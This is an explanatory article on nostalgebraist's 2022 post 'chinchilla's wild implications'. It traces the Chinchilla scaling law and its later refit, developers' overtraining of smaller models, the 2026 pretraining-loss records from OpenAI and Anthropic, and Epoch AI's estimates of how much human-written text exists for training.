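# nostalgebraist's "chinchilla's wild implications" (2022) and how its data-wall argument aged

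## The Chinchilla scaling law, the 2022 post and its reception

"chinchilla's wild implications" is an essay on large language models that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted on 31 July 2022 to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It draws on a formula that researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind had released four months earlier, named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it. nostalgebraist concluded from the formula that training data, rather than model size, had become the limit on progress. If so, developers were heading for a data wall, the point at which a training run needs more useful text than anyone can obtain.

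### Size, data and the training budget

A language model's size, N, is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it contains. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The pretraining loss, L, is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L and measures the same thing on another scale.

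Training a larger model, or training on more data, takes more computation. Running a model forward over one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and working out the adjustments to the parameters takes about 4N more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the approximation of 6N operations per token, or C ≈ 6ND for a whole run over D tokens. With a fixed budget C, doubling the size of the model halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. The split between size and data that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from N and D, so a developer can use it to find that split.

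Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a growing compute budget should go mainly into model size. They estimated that the best model size N grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data D as C^0.27. Ten times the compute therefore called for a model about 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. The list of leading models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) shows that developers followed this advice. The last column gives the number of tokens per parameter.

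| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### What DeepMind measured

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and data. The first took the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute. The second, called IsoFLOP, fixed the compute budget, varied the model's size and found the size with the lowest loss. The third fitted one formula to all the final losses. The methods gave exponents of 0.50,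 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of the best model size with compute, against Kaplan's 0.73. Size and data should therefore grow about equally, each by a little over three times when compute grows tenfold.

For the test, the team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's Gopher, with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, and exceeded the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla, with four times as much training text, is more likely to have already seen some of the test text, so they put more weight on the question-answering results than on the loss. They also acknowledge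 that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 study's error on its learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the adjustments shrink over a run, but that turned out to be a minor factor. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with small models and then removed its flaws one at a time. On one of their two datasets, the size exponent began at 0.84. It dropped to 0.71 when they counted the compute used by the model's last layer, and to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up phase at the start of training, which had been too long for small models. Matching the schedule to each run moved it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size, with no learning-rate decay, brought it to 0.50,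 in line with the equal-growth rule. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the earlier rule's bias to two related causes, leaving embedding parameters out of the count and using small models.

### The formula

The third method produced the equation on which later argument turned:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Together, the two penalties make up the reducible loss. In their appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues give E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

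With these exponents, doubling a model's size cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling its data cuts the data penalty by about 18%. Because the two penalties are added together, enlarging the model does not change the data penalty. A developer who runs out of text can keep adding computing power, but the loss will not fall below E + B/D^β.

### The argument in the post

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, a replication study from the research group Epoch AI, describe "chinchilla's wild implications" as a popular blog post that used DeepMind's fitted values to illustrate the idea that developers might be "running out of data" for larger language models. Taken at second hand from that description, the argument needs three premises:

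1. The fitted law holds, including for models much larger than those DeepMind measured.
2. Existing models are short of data rather than short of parameters.
3. The supply of usable text is limited, and close enough to what the law demands for the limit to matter.

DeepMind's paper supplied evidence for the first two and showed how steeply the demand for data would rise. The first of its three methods estimates that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens, about 15 times what Chinchilla used, while the fitted formula gives 94.1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues called for more attention to collecting data. But the equation has no term for how much text exists, so the law alone can't establish that there is a data wall, only how fast a developer would approach one.

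The gap between 21 and 94 trillion tokens was a warning sign, because estimates from three methods applied to largely the same experiments should not differ by a factor of four. The outlier came from the formula that nostalgebraist used.

### Gopher and Chinchilla under two fits

Besiroglu and colleagues tried to repeat the fit. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the paper, reading size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They excluded five outliers with very few tokens for their size and fitted the same equation to the remaining 240. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

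Putting the sizes and token counts of the two DeepMind models into the equation shows what the change does. (The entries are rounded, so some columns add up only to within 0.001.)

| | Gopher, 2022 constants | Gopher, 2024 refit | Chinchilla, 2022 constants | Chinchilla, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
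| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.132 | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 2.000 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Data penalty as share of reducible loss | 83% | 72% | 66% | 48% |

In the refit, the size penalty barely changes, the data penalty falls by about half, and the irreducible loss rises by a similar amount. Much of the loss that the first fit attributed to a shortage of data therefore comes, in the refit, from the unpredictability of text, which more data cannot reduce.

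At the compute-optimal split, moving a little compute from data to size does not lower the loss, so α times the size penalty must equal β times the data penalty. The data penalty's optimal share of the reducible loss is therefore α/(α + β), which is 55% with the 2022 constants and 49% with the refit. With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's share is 66%, which would mean it had far too little data, an odd result for a model designed to be compute-optimal. With the refit, Chinchilla is almost exactly at the optimum. Gopher's share is far above the optimum with either set of constants, so the premise that the models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on too little data stands.

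The refit weakens the more dramatic readings of the law. With the 2022 constants, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of 1.941, and Chinchilla would still beat it. With the refit, that model's loss would be 1.949, below Chinchilla's 1.974, and a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on the same tokens would match Chinchilla. This would take nearly seven times the compute, but it means that size can substitute for data to a degree that the original constants ruled out. The refit also lowers the forecast demand for data. A compute-optimal model of a trillion parameters would need about 16 trillion tokens instead of DeepMind's 94 trillion. That is still more than ten times Chinchilla's training set, and the requirement still grows nearly in proportion to model size, but any data wall would be further off.

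The original fit had two faults. The first was rounding. Comments in the source files of DeepMind's paper give β as 0.2849, but the paper prints it as 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded values, the data shares are about 81% for Gopher and 63% for Chinchilla, so rounding explains only a little of the gap in the table. The second fault, which explains most of the gap, was that DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the quantity it was minimizing so small that the program stopped before reaching the best answer, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The early stop also explains the narrow confidence interval on the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

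The refit brings the formula into line with DeepMind's other two methods. At Chinchilla's scale, the faulty constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, and the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. The new constants are still imprecise. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half the estimate, and for runs of 10^26 operations or more the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The shares in the table are subject to the same uncertainty.

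Later checks have mostly upheld the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper do not match the model designs listed beside them, with discrepancies of up to 15.2%. They reran the fit with three readings of the counts, and the optimal ratio stayed near 20 each time. They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying them all by a constant shifted the ratio but kept it steady as compute grew, and random noise mainly widened the error bars. Adding a constant to every count, or exaggerating the spread between small and large models, had a more serious effect because it made the optimal ratio change with the compute budget. The study shows that the result does not depend on a bookkeeping error, but because it uses DeepMind's old runs, it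 does not test whether other data or model designs would give the same ratio.

The agreement between methods is also less reassuring than it looks. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that the IsoFLOP method, the most widely used of the three, is biased whenever α and β differ, because it fits a symmetrical parabola to an asymmetrical loss curve. On perfect data generated from DeepMind's published formula, the error in the estimate is at most about 4%. The error is larger in real experiments. For Meta's Llama 3, the method overstated the optimal number of tokens by around 60% compared with a direct fit, wasting 6.5% of the training budget. Fitting the equation directly, which DeepMind did incorrectly in 2022, largely avoids the problem when done properly.

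*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve many users has reason to overtrain a smaller model, giving it more tokens than the compute-optimal number, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The ratio therefore doesn't limit how much text a developer might want.

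### Reception

The post received more than 400 points and 128 comments on LessWrong, and it also influenced researchers who publish formal papers. Besiroglu and colleagues list it among works that used the 2022 constants without checking them and that their correction might affect. The list also includes studies of the cost of running models and the carbon footprint of training, and some of Epoch AI's own earlier research.

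LessWrong's users also singled it out in their annual Review, in which they vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasting value. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that the site published 5,330 posts that year, of which 168 reached the final ballot by getting at least two preliminary votes and one written review. The 333 voters cast 5,007 votes. They could mark a post as good, important or extremely important, for 1, 4 or 9 points, or vote against it. "chinchilla's wild implications" finished 24th of the 161 posts with a positive score. (The list labels it 23 because the numbering starts at zero.) Most of the posts above it were about the danger of advanced AI or habits of reasoning, and hardly any were about how models are trained. The ranking reflects what a few hundred committed readers found valuable and doesn't test whether the post's forecast was accurate.

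Some readers rejected the post's conclusion from the start. In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter cited the post as a compelling case for treating data as a bottleneck and asked another why they disagreed. The second commenter replied that DeepMind's paper was mainly good news, because it showed every developer how to get a better model for the same money. They expected data shortages to come later and were confident that a rich industry could solve them, as an engineering problem about as hard as scaling up language models had been. They suggested transcribing all of YouTube, finding ways to learn more from a small dataset, filtering out text that interferes with training, adding images and other media, and paying a few billion dollars for more data. They had further reasons but thought it unwise to discuss them in public.

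Both sides accepted the scaling law and agreed that larger models would need far more data, but they disagreed about how hard that data would be to get.

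## How developers trained models after 2022, and what happened to loss

Over the next few years, developers found more text and trained on far more of it per parameter than the scaling law recommends. They did this mainly to reduce the cost of running their models, which the scaling law doesn't account for. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so a model half the size costs half as much to run for as long as it is in use.

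### The cost of running a model

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the calculation. DeepMind had fixed the compute budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's team fixed the loss instead and looked for the cheapest way to reach it over the model's whole life. The quantity to minimize is

6ND + 2ND_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write for its users. If D_inf is much smaller than the training set, the Chinchilla ratio is nearly right. As D_inf grows, the second term makes size more expensive, and the best choice becomes a smaller model trained on more text. The equation has no neat algebraic solution, so the team solved it numerically. A developer who wants to use it has to guess the demand before training starts.

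Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects users to send and receive 2 trillion tokens. Running that model would take 5.2 × 10^22 operations, while running a 7-billion-parameter model would take only 2.8 × 10^22. The smaller model has to train on more text to reach the same loss, which adds about 0.7 × 10^22 operations. The net saving is 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or 17% of the lifetime total, using DeepMind's 2022 constants. With the 2024 refit, the same swap saves about 28%, because training runs are shorter under the refit and running the model makes up more of the total.

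Counting operations understates the case for small models. Chips typically run at 40–60% of their peak speed during training, but that can drop to about 1% when a model generates text, because it produces one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more operations than the equal-quality model that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

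All this assumes that a small model keeps learning well past the compute-optimal point, where DeepMind had little data. The same team therefore trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling, and benchmark scores rose as it fell, though only the smallest model went past 1,000 tokens per parameter. The gains were also smaller than shorter runs would suggest. When the team fitted the Chinchilla equation only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, the irreducible loss E was 0.17, which would mean that more size and data could remove almost all of the loss. With the longer runs included, E was 1.45. Overtraining can therefore keep reducing running costs, but each further cut takes more text than the last.

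### Token counts

Meta's freely downloadable Llama models show how quickly training practice changed. The token counts come from Sardana and colleagues, and the last column gives the number of tokens per parameter.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
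| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |

Meta trained its largest Llama 2 model at fairly close to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, but trained Llama 3 8B at 94 times that ratio. Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens are nearly the 16 trillion that the refitted law recommends for a model with a trillion parameters. The law ties the demand for text to model size, but Llama 3 8B was trained on fifteen times as much text as LLaMA 7B, a model of almost the same size released 14 months earlier.

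For many newer models, "tokens per parameter" is ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those used to process a given token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, a downloadable model from 2025, has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. Twenty tokens per parameter would mean 4.7 trillion tokens by the total count and 440 billion by the active count. The compute needed to train and run the model depends mainly on the active count, since idle experts do no arithmetic. DeepMind fitted its law to models that use every parameter for every token, so we can't tell from the law alone which count to use.

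The leading closed laboratories rarely disclose such figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter. One reason they give is that smaller models cost less to serve to users. The other is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to generate a huge number of attempts, so a smaller one saves money even before release. Patel and Han name no models and give no source for the figure, so it is best read as an informed estimate. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Llama 3.

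### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how the pretraining loss of the leading models had changed. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for 13 of the company's models, beginning with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured each model on the same sample of its own code, held out of the training data. Pachocki wanted laboratories to use the measure when agreeing on limits to AI development, but the figures also bear directly on the data-wall argument.

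In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to log-perplexity, another name for the loss L. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the slower rate, the geometric average of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 2% a year, and at the faster rate it rises by about 17%. The steep line covers less than a year, and the ratio depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

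Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on perplexity than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them, was an exception and scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large, and an unreleased internal model did better still.

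That long flat stretch has possible causes other than a data wall, though anyone expecting a wall in 2025 could have taken it for one. As the work on running costs implies, a company that focuses on making models smaller and cheaper can make progress while the loss stays flat. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each is harder to guess, and the loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well, which could hide some real progress.

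### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later by gw's estimate, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together and then used computing power that it had not yet been able to exploit. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the null hypothesis that other explanations must beat. If the account is right, the steep fall should ease once OpenAI has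 worked through the backlog.

Mowshowitz takes the figures as further evidence that AI progress in general is speeding up and will probably continue to. The scaling law alone gives no reason to expect that. With the refitted constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so steady growth in compute produces smaller and smaller falls in loss. A sevenfold speed-up requires much faster growth in compute than before, better data, or better methods. gw's account includes a burst of both compute and better methods, so it can explain the speed-up without assuming that research itself has become faster.

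A third possibility is that the bend is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects it is, and that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve helps somewhat in choosing between these accounts. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years, when OpenAI's was relatively flat. This difference fits gw's explanation better than the data-wall explanation. Both companies could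 draw on the same public web, so a general shortage of text should have slowed Anthropic's progress too, unless it had a large private supply.

The two curves can be compared only roughly, and only by shape, because each company tested its models on different text. The same model would get a lower loss on repetitive code than on varied prose, which is harder to predict. The companies also use different tokenizers. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki's list of difficulties with the measure includes comparing it across laboratories and not knowing the lowest loss any model could reach. They think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set for all the companies.

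Even within one company, the record gives only loss by date. It omits parameters, tokens and compute, which matter most to the data-wall argument. In the Chinchilla formula, a fall in loss could come from a larger N or a larger D, or from cleaner data or a better training method, which would change the constants. A bigger model can lower its loss without any new text, as GPT-4.5 may have done. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the loss figures as evidence that pre-training has not plateaued, but would like to see them plotted against training compute. Raschka also mentions the share of code in the training mix as the sort of unglamorous detail that brings gains. Since OpenAI's test consists of code, raising that share could lower the measured loss without making a model any better at predicting ordinary prose.

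So the record disproves the idea that pretraining had permanently stopped improving. It doesn't show whether OpenAI was short of text in 2024, or how much of the later fall in loss came from finding or making more text.

### Better models without lower loss

OpenAI's models became much more capable during the years when their pretraining loss stayed flat. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The two had about the same loss after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

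The gap also appears in an older table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of results from many benchmarks. Three versions of GPT-4o score 128 to 130 and o3 scores 147, and o3's uncertainty range does not overlap with theirs. GPT-4.5, which improved on GPT-4o mainly by being larger, scores 137. For comparison, Gopher scores 104 and Chinchilla 111, though their ranges are wide and overlap.

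Pretraining loss could not have reflected o3's advantage, because OpenAI measured base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes the same point about Anthropic's curve. Techkoll, citing Kaplan's article, adds that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the Epoch index but almost no change in loss.

Reinforcement learning probably explains only part of these gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists several changes that arrived within a few months of one another: heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. Progress sped up around then on three of the study's four measures. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code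 and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, these gains are less general than those from a fall in pretraining loss might be.

Loss and benchmark scores also improved at different times. The best score on the Epoch index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. In early 2026 loss fell suddenly, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. If so, OpenAI's models would have improved through lower loss and better use of output tokens in different proportions at different times.

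In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit the later change to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it could not instead be the same gain from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI. Neither explanation depends on the supply of text.

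A claim that data limits AI progress in general therefore also assumes that models get better mainly by lowering their pretraining loss. That was false for OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pretraining still matters because, as Raschka puts it, it gives a model the knowledge that later training teaches it to use, and a poor base model could hold back everything built on it. It is unclear how soon base models would become a limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing ones are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are, AI would keep advancing even if pretraining stopped completely.

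## How much human-written text there is, and when it could run out

The post's argument depends on usable text being limited and the limit being near. Epoch AI estimated the supply in November 2022, a few months after the post appeared, and raised its estimate about thirtyfold in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites nostalgebraist for the claim that high-quality training data would soon become a bottleneck.

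### The 2022 forecast

Epoch AI's researchers projected the demand for text in two ways. They extrapolated the past growth of training datasets, and they used the Chinchilla law to calculate the compute-optimal amount of text from a forecast of developers' compute. They then compared demand with the stock of all language data and of the high-quality text that developers preferred. They expected training to use up the high-quality text before 2026 and the rest between 2030 and 2050.

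They had modelled high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, totalling about 10 trillion tokens. That figure soon proved too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In April of that year, news outlets ran headlines warning that the largest models could run out of new text within months, based on a Stanford report that included Epoch AI's projection. The study's leader told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that companies wouldn't really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

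### The 2024 estimate

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. "Effective" means adjusted for the quality of the text and the value of training on it more than once.

The calculation begins with the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find. The team estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, though the true number could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. When the team simulated the uncertainty in each input, the median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

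As a check, they also used figures reported by large platforms to estimate that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled this by the number of users in each year and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. This total includes pages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web.

Much of the indexed web is of little use for training. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues believed that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. Repeating the text raises the estimate. Earlier experiments suggested that training for several epochs, or passes through the data, could be equivalent to having 3 to 15 times as much text. The team capped the multiplier at 5 because the highest values would require a very inefficient number of passes.

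The two adjustments nearly cancel. Keeping about a fifth of the 510 trillion raw tokens leaves about 100 trillion different tokens, and counting each of those three or four times gives an effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion.

### Why the forecast moved

The team averaged two projections of demand. One extended the past growth of training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year, from the largest dataset in 2024, which held around 10 trillion tokens. The other tied dataset size to the expected growth of compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. Together they gave an 80% chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

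Two findings explain most of the change in the estimate since 2022. Carefully filtered web text trained better models than curated collections. Because the web is so much larger, this multiplied the estimate of high-quality text by five. Evidence that models could learn from repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five.

Yet a thirtyfold larger stock delayed the forecast date by only about four years, from 2024 to 2028, because demand that grows 2.4-fold a year grows thirtyfold in just under four years. At that rate, a tenfold error in the stock would shift the date by only about two and a half years. Growth in the web matters even less, because the team expected it to be between zero and 10% a year.

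### Newer estimates

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, also from 2024, counts images, video and audio as well as text, and estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, keeps the range for public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and finds that datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. It concludes that human text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole will not, provided synthetic data or other media prove useful enough.

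*AI in 2030* suggests that other media might multiply the public stock by ten or more, depending on how many tokens one assigns to a picture or a second of video. The 2024 study assumed about 30 for each, which gave 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and judged those stocks too small to prevent a bottleneck. Neither conversion measures how much a language model learns from a second of video compared with a paragraph of text.

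The text estimate has not changed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists work from April to November 2026, mostly on chips, data centres and computing capacity, but no new count of text. Parekh (2026), writing in the technology newsletter *AI* in October, still used the figure of 300 trillion.

### Raw, filtered and private text

The estimates cover very different kinds of text, and developers don't have access to all of it. Most open training datasets come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. FineWeb is one of those datasets, and KubeDojo's *The Data Exhaustion Limit*, a chapter of an online course, gives its size. The remaining figures come from Villalobos and colleagues.

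| Text | Tokens | Range |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, filtered from Common Crawl | 5 trillion | |
| FineWeb, filtered from Common Crawl | 15 trillion | |
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Effective stock of public text | 300 trillion | 100–1,000 trillion |
| Indexed web, unfiltered | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Social media and other closed platforms | about 1,000 trillion | |
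| Messaging apps | about 1,000 trillion | |
| Whole web, unfiltered | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are about 12% of the estimated total for Common Crawl, near the bottom of the 10–40% that Epoch AI considers usable. They are about a seventh of the 100 trillion unique tokens on which the effective stock is based. To reach the rest, a developer would have to filter less strictly and collect a great deal of text that Common Crawl lacks. A laboratory that relies on open datasets could therefore run short of text well before one that can crawl most of the web itself.

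Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much private text, even though it looks plentiful. Training on people's messages would gravely violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also likely to be worse training material than web pages, and competing companies control the platforms. Even using all of this text would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half.

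Developers can also buy text. In 2024 Fortune reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality sources and sometimes paying for them. By July 2026 AI companies were buying used books in bulk, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese business report. Single orders ranged from 1,000 to a million copies, and booksellers' sales rose about fivefold within months. These quantities are small for pretraining. Assuming an average of 80,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens, per book, a million different books contain 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 3 was trained on. Companies must therefore want books for their quality, or for knowledge that the web lacks.

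Commissioning new text would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

New web pages are no longer a reliable source of human writing. Parekh cites a study of Common Crawl in which Graphite researchers found that AI was writing more than half of new English-language articles by late 2024, and that its share then levelled off. Epoch AI left machine-written text out of its count, so the stock it estimates does not necessarily grow with the web.

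### When a training run would use up the stock

The Chinchilla ratio turns the stock into an amount of compute. Since C ≈ 6ND and, at 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20,

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

For D = 300 trillion tokens, this comes to 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Villalobos and colleagues give about 5 × 10^28, because they expect the stock to be closer to 400 trillion tokens when models use it all.

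Developers who overtrain, to make their models cheaper to run, reach the limit with less compute. If they use k times as many tokens per parameter, the model that uses up the stock is k times smaller, and

C = 0.3D²/k

Overtraining by a factor of 5, which Villalobos and colleagues consider reasonable for leading models, lowers the threshold to 5.4 × 10^27 operations and moves their projected date forward to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 lowers the threshold to 2.7 × 10^26 operations and moves the projected date to 2025.

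The largest known training runs of 2026 fall between those two thresholds. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a *New York Times* article, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 operations. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) attributes the figure to Epoch AI's estimates. An Epoch AI summary page still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run.

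A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* used hardware to calculate a similar figure for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud. About 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for three months at 40% of their peak speed, would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

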